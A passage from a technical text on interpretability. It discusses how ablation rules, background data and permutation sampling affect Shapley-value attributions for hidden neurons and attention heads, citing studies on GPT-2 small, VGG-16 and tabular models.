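| Mean reference (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With (0, 0) as the reference, the output is positive only when both units are present, so they share the credit equally. With (2, 0), $h_1$ is 2 whether it is present or absent, so $h_2$ gets all the credit. Averaging the two cases gives 0.25 for $h_1$ and 0.75 for $h_2$. The mean reference instead sets an absent $h_1$ to 1, which is too low to raise the output above zero even when $h_2$ is present. Both units are therefore necessary, and the values no longer reflect that $h_1$ was already high in half the background.

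*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) names both versions as they apply to input features. Baseline Shapley uses one reference, and Random Baseline Shapley averages the Baseline Shapley values over references drawn from a distribution. Because Shapley values are additive, averaging them over references gives the same result as averaging the payoffs and computing the values once. If the rest of the network is linear, using the mean reference also gives this result, with fewer runs.

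Analysts who draw replacements at random instead of using the whole background should use the same draw in the runs with and without the unit. Otherwise, part of the measured difference would come from the change in replacements. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), which ranks attention heads in the language model GPT-2 small, draws one replacement per head and keeps it fixed across the states it compares.

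### The constant that does least damage

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, point out that replacing an activation can harm the output in two ways. Deletion removes information about the input. Spoofing inserts false information, which can make the network respond as if to another input or create a combination of activations that never arose in training. Only deletion should count in a measure of how much a component's information matters.

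Their method, optimal ablation, holds the component at the constant

$$a^* = \arg\min_a E_X\bigl[L(M(X; a),\, M(X))\bigr].$$

Here $M(X)$ is the network's normal output on input $X$, $M(X; a)$ is its output with the component held at $a$, and $L$ measures how far apart the two are. Li and Janson usually start from the mean activation and adjust it by gradient descent.

The mean may not be the best constant to hold a neuron at. For example, a neuron's activation $h$ might be 0 on half the inputs and 2 on the other half, with the network's output equal to $\mathrm{ReLU}(h - 1)$, which is 0 or 1. Holding $h$ at its mean of 1 makes the output 0 every time, so the average squared error is 0.5. Holding it at zero gives the same error, as does drawing a random activation from the data. Holding it at 1.5 makes the output 0.5 every time and reduces the error to 0.25, the lowest possible with any constant.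 Half the error under the other rules is therefore due to spoofing, meaning that it comes from the inserted value rather than from the loss of the neuron's information.

A replacement value that does not depend on the input cannot do less damage than the best constant. If the value is random, its damage is an average of the damage from the constants it might take, and that average cannot be lower than the damage from the best constant.

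Li and Janson tested the rules on the attention heads and larger processing blocks of GPT-2 small, which had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the answer is "John". For the median component, optimal ablation caused 11.1 per cent as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0 per cent as much as mean ablation and 17.7 per cent as much as using randomly drawn activations.

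The rules also ranked the components differently. Li and Janson used counterfactual ablation as the benchmark, which replaces a component's activation with its activation on the same sentence with different names. The rank correlation with this benchmark was 0.907 for optimal ablation, 0.828 for random activations, 0.825 for the mean and 0.590 for zero. Because the benchmark is itself a rule for switching components off, these correlations measure how closely each rule agrees with it, not how accurate each rule is.

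These effects come from removing one component at a time. Li and Janson note that their rule can also supply the payoffs for Shapley values, but the best constant for a neuron when everything else works may be a poor one when thousands of others are off. Fitting new constants for every coalition would take a great deal of computation. If the analyst fits them once and keeps them, optimal ablation becomes a game with a single fixed reference, and the constants are no longer guaranteed to do the least damage in every coalition. They also minimise average damage over a dataset, so they suit global attribution better than an explanation of one output.

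### Should a silent neuron get credit?

A ReLU neuron outputs zero whenever its total is negative, so many neurons are silent on any one input. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues prove in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* that a silent neuron has a Shapley value of zero in a single-layer game with a reference of zero. Switching off a silent neuron replaces a zero with a zero, so no coalition's payoff changes. This is also why the backup unit in the previous section got nothing. Khakzar and colleagues consider this result correct because they interpret a positive activation as a sign that some feature is in the image and zero as a sign that it is missing.

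The proof doesn't carry over to the whole-network game, where switching off earlier units can activate a silent neuron, as it did the backup unit. Khakzar and colleagues found many such neurons when they studied pruning, which searches for a small part of a network that gives the same response as the whole. They ran several pruning methods on an image classifier, VGG-16, with 1,000 photographs, and kept a tenth of the neurons each time. With a greedy method that they designed to expose the problem, about 69 per cent of the selected neurons had been silent in the intact network. With the method that selected the fewest silent neurons, the figure was still about 8 per cent.

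A silent neuron can also receive credit in a single-layer game if the reference is not zero. Suppose the output is $f = 5 - 3h$, the neuron is silent ($h = 0$) on the explained input, and its mean over the background is 1. The output is 5 and the average background output is 2. The neuron's value is therefore +3, because it lowers the output by 3 on average over the background but does not lower it on this input.

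Whether that inactivity should count depends on what the explanation is for. If the aim is to explain why this photograph scored 5 when a typical one scores 2, the neuron's inactivity is the entire answer. The zero rule would give the neuron no credit, because setting an inactive neuron to zero leaves the output at 5. If the aim is to list the detectors that fired, zero is the better reference. A non-zero reference makes the list much harder to read, because any inactive neuron that is sometimes active in the background data can receive credit.

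Khakzar and colleagues' interpretation of zero also applies only to ReLU neurons. An attention head's output can be positive or negative, so zero does not mean the head is inactive. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of components in language models, says that zero is an arbitrary value to the model and that there is no reason to expect it to be neutral.

### When two neurons always agree

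The marginal and conditional versions of SHAP have counterparts for hidden units. The background rule uses the marginal one, independent replacement, which replaces the missing activations without regard to those of the units still present. Conditional replacement draws the missing activations from cases where the units still present have matching activations.

Suppose $h_1$ and $h_2$ are always equal, both being 0 half the time and 1 half the time. The output is $f = h_1$, so $h_2$ has no effect on it. On an input where both are 1, the output is 1 and the average output is 0.5, which leaves a difference of 0.5 to divide between the two neurons.

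| Units present | Payoff, independent | Payoff, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $h_1$ only | 1 | 1 |
| $h_2$ only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Values of $h_1$ and $h_2$ | 0.5 and 0 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

The payoffs differ only when $h_2$ is present alone. Under conditional replacement, $h_2 = 1$ implies that $h_1$ is also 1, so $h_2$ raises the payoff even though the output does not depend on $h_2$.

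The dispute over which rule is right arose for input features. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give a version of this example and defend independent replacement on causal grounds. They reason that a model's inputs cause its output, and that we learn the effect of a cause by setting it, not by observing it. Observing that $h_2$ is 1 changes what we should expect $h_1$ to be, but setting $h_2$ to 1 does not affect $h_1$. They argue that independent replacement, which Lundberg and Lee had offered only as a shortcut, is the right quantity, and that researchers who tried to improve on it were mistaken.

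Sundararajan and Najmi also object to giving credit to inputs that a model never uses. They trained a linear model to predict diabetes progression from ten measurements. The model ignored seven of them, but conditional replacement gave those seven non-zero Shapley values. The null-player property still holds, because it concerns the payoff $v$, and including $h_2$ changes $v$. But anyone who relies on the property probably wants a guarantee about the model.

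Their other objection, which matters even more for neurons, is that conditioning on even one feature leaves only the explained input if no other example shares any of its feature values. The first feature added then receives all the credit, so averaging over orders gives every feature an equal share. Positive activations are real numbers that rarely repeat exactly, so exact matching would tend to give all the active neurons in a layer the same credit, whatever their weights. Accepting near matches avoids this, but the values then depend on how close a match has to be.

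Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, defend conditional replacement, again for inputs. They argue mainly that independent replacement splices examples into inputs unlike any in the training data, on which a model can behave arbitrarily. They tested this on a model that detects unusual data points. Each point had 20 features, and the unusual points broke the normal pattern in the first five. Under independent replacement, the five features with the largest Shapley values were not the first five in a quarter of cases at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest. The errors arose because splicing ordinary points together produced new unusual ones.

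They also showed that independent replacement can hide a model's reliance on sensitive information. They adjusted an income classifier until its Shapley value for sex was zero under independent replacement, although it made the same predictions as the original for 98.5 per cent of the data. Under conditional replacement, the explanations of the two classifiers were similar.

In another test, Frye and colleagues trained a separate model on each subset of ten features and computed each feature's average contribution to accuracy. These averages agreed with the conditional values for a single model trained on all ten. Conditional values therefore indicate how well a feature predicts the answer, whether or not the model uses that feature directly.

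This makes sense for an auditor, who cares whether sex influences a decision, even through other columns of the table. For hidden neurons, the case for independent replacement seems stronger. Someone who asks which neurons produce an output does not want to credit $h_2$, which has no effect on it. Like the probes in the previous section, conditional replacement could even credit a neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero, if its activation were correlated with neurons that do affect the output.

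*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third approach for input features. It counts the effects of one feature on another, and separates a feature's direct effect from its indirect ones. In an ordinary feedforward network, neurons in the same layer do not feed into one another, so setting one does not change the others. Within a single layer, this approach should therefore give the same values as independent replacement.

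Neither rule is safe in every case. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) tests both on the words of a film review, "plot is fun but confusing", which a classifier had labelled negative. Both rank "fun" among the two most influential words, although the ranking the researchers treat as faithful puts it last.

### Activations that never occur

The argument about unrealistic inputs still applies to independent replacement inside a network. Add one unit to the last example, so that the output becomes

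$$f = h_1 + 10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 - h_2).$$

Because $h_1$ and $h_2$ are always equal, the new term is always zero and the network behaves as before. But the coalition containing only $h_1$ sometimes combines $h_1 = 1$ with $h_2 = 0$, which gives an output of 11. Independent replacement now gives $h_1$ a value of 3 and $h_2$ a value of −2.5, instead of 0.5 and 0. The conditional values remain 0.25 each. Training might not remove such a term, because it never affects the output on real data.

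*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that swapping individual activations between examples will almost always create unnatural combinations, given enough swaps. Suppose the natural activations of two neurons fill a disc of radius 1 centred at the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on its edge, but taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc. The same can happen with any shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the neurons' axes.

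Grant and colleagues stress that leaving the natural range is not always harmful, because the difference may have no effect on later layers. It is harmful when an unnatural combination of activations turns on a pathway that is inactive in normal use, like the extra term above.

Li and Janson argue that unnatural combinations of activations are nearly unavoidable in hidden layers, because the other neurons in a layer usually determine a neuron's activation almost exactly. They therefore consider it more useful to ask whether a replacement feeds misleading information into the later computation than whether it is natural. The same dependence also limits conditional replacement. If the other neurons are present and determine the missing activation, a conditional draw restores the original value, so removing the neuron has no effect. A neuron can then receive credit only in coalitions small enough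 to leave its activation uncertain.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers can detect harmful combinations. They added pathways that were silent on every test prompt to four language models, then replaced internal activations to change the models' answers. They switched the added pathways off to find which of the changed answers depended on them. On a task that required choosing between "he" and "she", two common measures of an activation's distance from natural ones identified these answers less well than chance, scoring 0.21 to 0.46 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

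Liu and Chen got better results with a test of the later layers, in which they forced the units to stay within their normal ranges and measured how much of the answer disappeared. The test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual units outside those ranges, but it was unreliable when every unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

Liu and Chen also applied the test to unmodified models. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions depended on later units leaving their normal ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30 per cent for one kind of intervention, found by a search that had to avoid the direction that normally carries the relevant information. The low figures are only mildly reassuring for Shapley values, because Liu and Chen changed activations at one place in the network, whereas a whole-network coalition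 can replace units in every layer at once.

### Comparing rankings under different rules

Several recent studies have checked whether their findings about hidden units hold under different ablation rules. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) applies zero, mean and counterfactual ablation to neurons in Qwen2.5-32B. For each of four domains, the researchers switched off the 0.1 per cent of neurons with the highest attribution scores. Under all three rules, accuracy in a domain fell more when they removed its own neurons than when they removed another domain's. Because they removed the same neurons each time, the result shows that the effect of removing a chosen group is robust to the choice of rule, but not that each rule would have selected that group.

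*Conditional Co-Ablation* scores heads to identify backups, which take over when other heads fail. It recomputes the ranking with switched-off heads replaced by zeros, means, activations from other prompts, or random values with the same mean and spread. The ranking identified the backup heads about equally well under all four rules. Li and Janson studied the same model on the same kind of sentence and found a rank correlation of only 0.590 between zero and counterfactual ablation. Both results can hold because rankings can agree about a few important heads and disagree about the rest. The two papers' scores also measure different things, and Li and Janson rank processing blocks as well as heads.

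These comparisons test the effect of removing particular units or small groups, not Shapley values. A Shapley value also averages over coalitions in which most units are absent. When half of Inception-v3's filters are off, for example, 8,608 filters output replacement values at once. Agreement between rules on small removals is therefore weak evidence that they would produce the same Shapley ranking.

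## How the choice of background data changes the attribution

An analyst who fills absent units from background examples must still choose those examples. They could be a hundred random training photographs, every photograph of one rival class, or a single black image. The same neurons can rank differently under each background, even though the network and the explained input stay the same.

### An attribution is an average over references

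With only one background example $r$, a coalition's payoff is the output when the absent units take their activations from $r$:

$$v_r(S) = f(x_S;\, r_{\bar S}).$$

Here $x$ holds the activations on the explained input and $f$ is the rest of the network. Merrick and Taly (2019) call this a single-reference game in *The Explanation Game*. Its Shapley values sum to $f(x) - f(r)$, so they divide the difference between two particular outputs.

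With a background $B$ of $m$ examples, the payoff is the average of these single-reference payoffs. Because Shapley values are additive, they average in the same way:

$$\phi_i(B) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{r \in B} \phi_i(r),$$

where $\phi_i(r)$ is unit $i$'s value against the reference $r$ alone. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) proves this for input features, to justify a practice that other researchers had adopted without a proof. Nothing in the argument depends on whether the players are inputs or hidden units.

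The same sum shows what happens when an analyst mixes two backgrounds. If a share $\lambda$ of the examples comes from population $Q$ and the rest from population $P$, grouping the terms gives

$$\phi_i(\text{mix}) = (1-\lambda)\,\phi_i(P) + \lambda\,\phi_i(Q).$$

A neuron with a Shapley value of 2 against cats and 6 against cars therefore has a value of 3 against a background that is three-quarters cats and one-quarter cars. An analyst who stores each neuron's value against each reference can calculate the neuron's value for any other weighting of those references without rerunning the network.

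This mixing rule applies only to signed values. A neuron worth +2 against $P$ and −2 against $Q$ has an absolute value of 2 under either background but 0 under an even mix, so a ranking by absolute value can place it lower under the mix than under either background alone. The rule also fails for the mean reference, unless the rest of the network is linear, and for conditional replacement, where the references used depend on the coalition.

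### Reversing a ranking

Take two hidden neurons with the output

$$f = 3h_1 + 4h_2$$

and activations of (2, 1) on the explained input, so that the output is 10. As with SHAP on a linear model, each neuron's value is its weight times the difference between its activation and its background mean.

| Background mean | Value of $h_1$ | Value of $h_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 6 | 4 | 10 |
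| (1.5, 0) | 1.5 | 4 | 5.5 |

The neuron $h_1$ ranks above $h_2$ against the first background but well below it against the second, because an activation of 2 is only slightly higher than usual there. By the mixing rule, if a share $\lambda$ of the background comes from the second population, $h_1$ has a value of $6 - 4.5\lambda$. This equals $h_2$'s value of 4 when $\lambda$ is 4/9, so raising the share from 40 to 50 per cent reverses the ranking.

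Geada, Teofili and colleagues (2021), in *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit*, give a similar example for input features. Their model adds up four inputs, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Against a background of zeros, the inputs' Shapley values are also 1, 2, 3 and 4. Against 100 random points with coordinates between 0 and 10, the Shapley values are −3.85, −3.23, −2.34 and −0.93. Apart from rounding, these sum to the difference between the model's output (10) and its average output on the background (20.36).

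In this example, the fourth input has the highest signed value against both backgrounds. But ranking by absolute value reverses the order and moves the first input from last place to first.

The negative values make sense as an explanation of why the output is 10 when outputs are usually about 20, because every input is below its usual level and the first is the furthest below. Geada and colleagues, however, consider these values less intuitive and a poor reflection of how the model works.

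### What each background compares

The next example uses three neurons that contribute to an image classifier's score for "dog":

$$f = 4e + 3u + 2s.$$

The edge neuron $e$ outputs 1 on every photograph, the fur neuron $u$ outputs 1 on dogs and cats, and the muzzle neuron $s$ outputs 1 only on dogs. All three output 0 otherwise, including on a blank image. The dataset has equal numbers of dogs, cats and cars. The photograph being explained shows a dog, so its score is 9.

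| Background | Edge neuron | Fur neuron | Muzzle neuron | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three classes | 0 | 1 | 1.33 | 2.33 |
| Cats | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Other dogs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blank image | 4 | 3 | 2 | 9 |

Using the blank image as background reverses the ranking obtained with all three classes. The edge neuron, which is equally active on every photograph, ranks first against the blank image but gets zero credit against any set of real photographs. In a single-layer game, it would get zero even if the output were nonlinear, because replacing its activation with an identical one does not change the output. Real neurons that are active on every image usually vary somewhat in how active they are, and they get credit for that variation.

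The edge neuron should get zero credit when explaining why the network gives this photograph a higher "dog" score than it gives a photograph of a cat. But removing the neuron would lower the photograph's score by 4, so a credit of zero would mislead someone deciding which neurons to delete.

Merrick and Taly found the same effect for input features in a model that recommends applicants for a job as a mover. The model recommends an applicant only if he is male and good at lifting, so it treats the two features symmetrically. In their population, 90 per cent of applicants are male and 50 per cent are good at lifting. For a man who is good at lifting, being male gets a value of 0.05 and lifting gets 0.45, because being male hardly distinguishes him from the other applicants. If the references are instead spread evenly over the four combinations of the two features, each feature gets 0.375.

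When the background includes all classes, the values also depend on how many examples each class has. Against cars alone, the fur neuron has a value of 3 and the muzzle neuron 2. If cars made up 80 per cent of the dataset and dogs and cats 10 per cent each, the fur neuron's value would be 2.4 and the muzzle neuron's 1.8. This would reverse their order in the table. Adding photographs of cars to the dataset can therefore change the explanation of the output for a dog without retraining the network.

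A background from the same class shows what is unusual about the explained example. Here, the values against other dogs are all zero because the three neurons respond identically to every dog. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) compares several backgrounds for input features and finds that one centred on the explained example gives non-zero values only for functions with strong curvature or symmetry around that point. For a linear function, the contributions from references above and below the example cancel.

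A background of similar examples can help explain an anomaly. *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) picks background readings that closely resemble the anomalous one. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) treats the training data as the natural default, but also proposes clustering them and using the cluster that matches the example being explained. Both selection rules are for input features. With hidden units, a closely matched background would give little credit to units whose activations are similar in the example and the background, even if the output depends heavily on them.

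Biases can activate neurons even when the input image is blank, and a blank image can also produce a definite prediction. In *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution*, a working paper about input features, Hentschel (2026) trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and measured how far its output for each background was from its average output. On a standardised scale, the distance was 2.13 for a black image, 0.83 for the average image and 0.27 for a random sample of 100 images. When the background is a black image, part of the credit therefore accounts for the difference between the network's output for black and its average output.

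### How many references are enough?

Choosing background examples at random adds sampling noise to the Shapley values, which shrinks as the number of examples grows. If a neuron's value is averaged over $m$ independent references, its standard error is the standard deviation across references divided by $\sqrt{m}$.

To decide which of two neurons ranks higher, an analyst should look at the difference between their values against the same reference. Suppose this difference is 0.1 on average and has a standard deviation of 0.8 across references. For the average to be two standard errors from zero,

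$$0.1 = \frac{2 \times 0.8}{\sqrt m}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad m = 16^2 = 256.$$

With 100 references, the standard error is 0.08, and if the errors are roughly normal, the two neurons are ranked in the wrong order about one time in ten. If the average difference were 0.05, it would reach two standard errors only with 1,024 references.

More references do not help if they come from the wrong population. Sampling a million cats gives a very precise comparison with cats, which can still differ from the comparison with cars. Merrick and Taly recommend confidence intervals because SHAP-style methods often use small samples without reporting the uncertainty, but these intervals reflect only sampling noise.

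Yuan, Liu and colleagues measured this noise for input features in *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Background Data Size* (2022). They trained a network to predict deaths in intensive care from 44,918 hospital admissions, and explained its predictions for 13,476 of them. They drew 100 random backgrounds at each of several sizes from 100 to 1,000. For each background, they ranked the 21 variables by the sum of their absolute SHAP values.

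Increasing the background from 100 to 1,000 examples reduced the variance of the SHAP values by a factor of 5 to 23, depending on the variable. The square-root rule predicts a factor of 10. For age, the summed variance fell from 153 to 11.

They then compared every pair of the 100 rankings, one quarter of the ranking at a time. The order score depends on how many neighbouring pairs of variables appear in the same order in both rankings. The membership score is the number of variables that both rankings place in that quarter, divided by the number that at least one of them places there. Both scores range from 0 to 1.

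| Part of the ranking | Order, 100 references | Order, 1,000 references | Membership, 100 references | Membership, 1,000 references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top quarter | 0.478 | 0.657 | 0.903 | 0.936 |
| Second quarter | 0.269 | 0.476 | 0.787 | 0.855 |
| Third quarter | 0.360 | 0.624 | 0.832 | 0.911 |
| Bottom quarter | 0.619 | 0.818 | 0.950 | 0.993 |

The scores form a U-shape, with the most and least important variables more stable than those in between. This is partly due to the measure, because a variable in the top quarter can leave that quarter only by falling, while one in the second quarter can leave by rising or falling.

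The order in the middle of the ranking was still very unreliable. The order score is the fourth root of the share of matching pairs, so two rankings that agree on half the pairs score 0.84. The average was only 0.269, which means that most comparisons had no matching pairs.

Yuan and colleagues advise using as large a background as computing resources allow, possibly the whole training set. They studied one dataset and one network and did not determine an optimal size. *Using 23 Years of ACS/SBC Data to Understand Backgrounds* (2026), which applies SHAP to a model of the background signal in a Hubble camera, reports no gain in reliability beyond 250 references. This number depends on how close together the features' values are and how much they vary, so it does not carry over to other models.

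Hwang and colleagues found that changing only the background data can change which feature ranks first. They kept each trained model fixed and explained every case five times, using a new random background of 100 rows each time. With a transformer for tabular data, the top-ranked feature differed in 4.4 per cent of pairs of runs on German Credit, a small dataset of loan applicants, and in 5.9 per cent on a small diabetes dataset. On Give Me Some Credit, which has 45,000 borrowers, it differed in 42.9 per cent.

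They suggest that the features' values on that dataset are often small and close together, so modest noise changes their order. The set of top three features changed less often with a larger background, differing in 49 per cent of pairs of runs with 100 references and in 19 per cent with 1,600.

Most of this instability would not have shown up in the distances between full sets of SHAP values. At 100 references, the distances between runs on Give Me Some Credit almost never exceeded what Hwang and colleagues expected from a random benchmark, even where the top three features often changed. Small numerical changes can therefore matter a lot to someone who reads only the top few features.

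A model gave one applicant in the German Credit data a 94 per cent probability of being a bad risk. No feature ranked in the top three in more than three of the five runs, and the applicant's credit history ranked anywhere from third to eleventh. The typical applicant's explanation was much steadier, with three features that each ranked in the top three in at least four runs. The background draw may not account for all the variation, because the estimator also sampled coalitions of the 16 features.

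### When a stable background is the wrong one

Analysts can reduce sampling noise by summarising the background data instead of drawing rows at random. K-means clustering groups similar examples and replaces each group with a central point. Hwang and colleagues found that this greatly reduced variation between runs but often moved the explanations away from those based on the full training data.

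For a decision tree on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the top three features differed from the full-data result in 89 per cent of comparisons when the background was 100 K-means cluster centres, and in 6 per cent when it was 100 random rows. Cluster centres need not be real examples, and together they form a different population from the full data. More runs cannot correct that difference, so agreement between runs is poor evidence that a background represents the intended population.

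Geada and colleagues got better results with K-means. On a model of California house prices, average attributions were similar whether the background data was random rows, 100 cluster centres or all 16,512 training examples. Hwang and colleagues used a stricter test, checking the top three features case by case, and a different model and dataset. An analyst who wants to use cluster centres can first compare the attributions for a few cases with those from the full training data.

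In the same test, Geada and colleagues also generated a background of artificial examples whose predicted prices were close to the lowest price in the training data. Almost all the SHAP values became positive, since almost every house cost more than that. This background produced very different values because they now explained why a house costs more than the cheapest ones.

The class balance of the background data can also change the ranking. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2022), in *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models*, used the same intensive-care records, in which 8.8 per cent of patients died. They compared the SHAP values of input variables computed with backgrounds containing 8.8 and 50 per cent deaths. Heart rate, lactate and several blood-pressure measures rose in the ranking, while creatinine, haemoglobin and temperature fell. The variables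 at the very top and bottom barely moved.

Liu and colleagues argue that the balanced background is better. It removed 11 of 14 points that did not fit the overall relationship between a variable's level and its SHAP value. They also trained new models on only the highest-ranked variables and measured the AUC, the probability that a model predicts a higher risk for a random patient who died than for a random survivor. With the top three variables, the AUC was 0.733 for the original ranking and 0.747 for the balanced-background ranking, but by the top twelve there was no difference.

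This is weak evidence for balancing. The gain of 0.014 is about as large as the margin of error on the original network's AUC (0.827, 95 per cent interval 0.814 to 0.841). Backgrounds with 20, 30 or 40 per cent deaths brought little or no improvement. And a variable that helps a newly trained model may not be one the original network relied on.

By the mixing rule, a variable's Shapley value is a weighted average of its value against survivors and its value against patients who died. Balancing the background only changes the weights, from 91.2 and 8.8 per cent respectively to 50 per cent each. Reporting the two values separately would give a doctor more information than either average, because the doctor could see whether a variable distinguishes a patient from survivors, from those who died, or from both.

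### From input features to hidden units

The experiments above all measured credit for input features. Few studies appear to have directly tested how background data affect Shapley values for hidden units. The averaging, mixing and square-root rules apply to hidden units without change. The number of references needed for a stable ranking does not carry over, because it depends on how much the values vary and how close together they are.

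Hidden units probably need larger backgrounds, because a layer can have thousands of neurons, while Yuan and colleagues ranked 21 variables. If the values of 1,000 neurons are spread over a range of 10, neighbours in the ranking differ by about 0.01. With the same standard deviation of 0.8 as before, separating two neighbours by two standard errors takes 25,600 references. A full ordering is therefore unrealistic for most layers, although a group of neurons with much higher values than the rest may be easy to identify.

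Some neurons are also active on very few examples. If a neuron is active on one image in 200, a random background of 100 images contains no active example about 61 per cent of the time. When neither the background nor the explained input activates the neuron, its Shapley value in a single-layer game is exactly zero. The value can be large if the background does include an active example, since one strong activation among 100 references noticeably changes the average.

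The last hidden layer is much easier to handle because class scores, before the network converts them into probabilities, are usually a linear function of that layer's activations. When they are, the formula from the reversal example applies. An analyst can then compute the background means over the whole training set, with one run of the network per example, instead of sampling a background. The analyst still has to choose whether the background should cover all classes or only a rival class.

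### Is any background neutral?

Every background supplies particular activations, so none is an obviously neutral point of comparison. An average over a dataset depends on which examples people collected. Drawing references uniformly from all possible inputs avoids that dependence, but Merrick and Taly warn that these references can include so many irrelevant outliers that they hide the behaviour of interest.

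Some researchers have tried to define neutrality by the model's output. *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (2020) argues that the usual reference of zeros can mislead, and proposes a single reference at which the model's output is neutral. For a classifier, this is a point on the boundary between two decisions. Hentschel objects that such a point may be unlike any real example. He proposes instead a set of real examples whose predictions are all close to the model's average prediction.

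One of Hentschel's own examples shows that backgrounds with the same neutral output can give different attributions. The model is $f = (x_1 - 1)^2 + x_2$, with independent inputs that have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its average output is 2. The table gives the average SHAP values against three backgrounds that all have this average output.

| Background | Average value of $x_1$ | Average value of $x_2$ |
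|---|---|---|
| One artificial point with an output of 2 | 1.68 | −1.62 |
| 101 real examples with outputs near 2 | 0.62 | −0.56 |
| The whole population | 0 | 0 |

The examples with outputs near 2 tend to have a higher $x_2$ than the population, so a typical point gets a negative SHAP value for $x_2$ when they are the background. Hentschel considers them the natural background for asking why an output differs from the average. But the whole population has the same average output, so the SHAP values for any explained point sum to the same difference with either background. The Shapley axioms do not determine which of the two to use.

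Hentschel's method has the practical advantage of always selecting the same examples from a given dataset and model. Rankings computed with different random backgrounds of 100 images of digits shared only about 92 per cent of their ten most important pixels. The method could also work for hidden units, since an analyst can select examples by the network's output and then record the activations they produce at any layer.

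Another proposal is to learn the reference values, which *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) does for image pixels. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, the Shapley values computed with learned references were concentrated on the objects, while those computed with a reference of zeros were concentrated on the surroundings. The explanations from learned references look more sensible, but a network can rely on the surroundings to recognise an object, and a good explanation would then have to show that.

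Tests of faithfulness, which check whether an attribution matches the model's behaviour, may not show which reference to use either. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) compared a reference of zero with the input's own mean on two physics problems and found no meaningful difference in faithfulness. But it warns that the two references can produce uncorrelated attributions, because they answer different questions, and recommends reporting the reference with the attribution.

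Merrick and Taly go further and recommend choosing the question before the background. An analyst who wants to know why a network chose "dog" over "cat" should use cats as references, estimate the values with their uncertainty, and present them as a comparison with cats. Two analysts who use different backgrounds can then get different neuron rankings without contradicting each other. This reply is the most convincing, but it is little help to someone who wants a single list of a network's important neurons.

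Someone who cannot choose a single background dataset can report a range of SHAP values. *The Distributional Uncertainty of the SHAP Score in Explainable Machine Learning* (2024) defines a set of plausible distributions for the input data and studies how to find each feature's lowest and highest SHAP values over that set.

The mixing rule makes it easy to find the range of a hidden neuron's values across mixtures of several populations. The analyst computes the value against each population, and the value against any mixture lies between the lowest and highest of these. If one neuron has a higher signed value than another under each population, it also does under every mixture. In the dog example, the muzzle neuron is never below the edge neuron for mixtures of dogs, cats and cars, but the order of the fur and muzzle neurons depends on the mixture. If the blank image is also allowed as a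 background, the muzzle neuron is no longer guaranteed to be at or above the edge neuron. The range is therefore informative only if the analyst chooses suitable populations.

*RelShap* (2026) argues that the reference data have a negligible effect on explanations of input features as long as their distribution matches the training data. This is plausible for large backgrounds, since two large samples from the same population give similar values, but it does not help an analyst choose between populations.

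*RelShap* also cites earlier work, Fool SHAP, as evidence that a manipulated background can substantially distort SHAP explanations. Because Shapley values are averaged over the background references, someone who wants to hide a model's reliance on a feature or neuron can favour references against which its Shapley value is close to zero. Committing to a background before computing any values makes this harder.

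## Estimating the values by sampling combinations of neurons

One layer of GPT-2 small has 12 attention heads, which can form $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ coalitions, few enough to evaluate them all and calculate the heads' Shapley values exactly. But each additional unit doubles the number of coalitions, and the 256 experts of Mixtral 8x7B can form about $10^{77}$. Boetius and colleagues note that the exact calculation is #P-hard for neural networks, so no known method avoids this growth in general. Researchers therefore estimate the values from the payoffs of a small sample of coalitions.

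### Switching units off in a random order

The usual method, permutation sampling, follows from the definition of the Shapley value as an average over orders:

1. Measure the payoff of the full network.
2. Draw a random order of the units.
3. Switch the units off one by one in that order, measuring the payoff after each.
4. Credit each unit with the drop in payoff that followed when it went off.
5. Repeat with new orders and average each unit's drops.

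The drops in any one order add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$, so the estimates have the correct total no matter how few orders one draws. Each estimate is also correct on average, and its standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of orders.

In the earlier example $y = \min(1,\, h_1 + h_2) + 0.6\,h_3$, the sampling noise comes entirely from the interaction between $h_1$ and $h_2$. Switching off $h_3$ lowers $y$ by 0.6 in every order, so a single order gives its exact value. Switching off the first of $h_1$ and $h_2$ leaves $y$ unchanged, and switching off the second lowers it by 1. The drops for each of these units are therefore 0 or 1, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. After 100 orders, the standard error is 0.05, which is only just small enough to rank $h_3$ first with some confidence.

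Following each order with its reverse removes this noise. If $h_1$ is switched off before $h_2$ in one order, it is switched off after $h_2$ in the other, so its two drops are always 0 and 1, which average 0.5. An order and its reverse are enough to give the exact values whenever units interact only in pairs. *Shift-Invariant Attribute Scoring for Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks via Shapley Value* uses reversed orders to estimate the values of hidden neurons.

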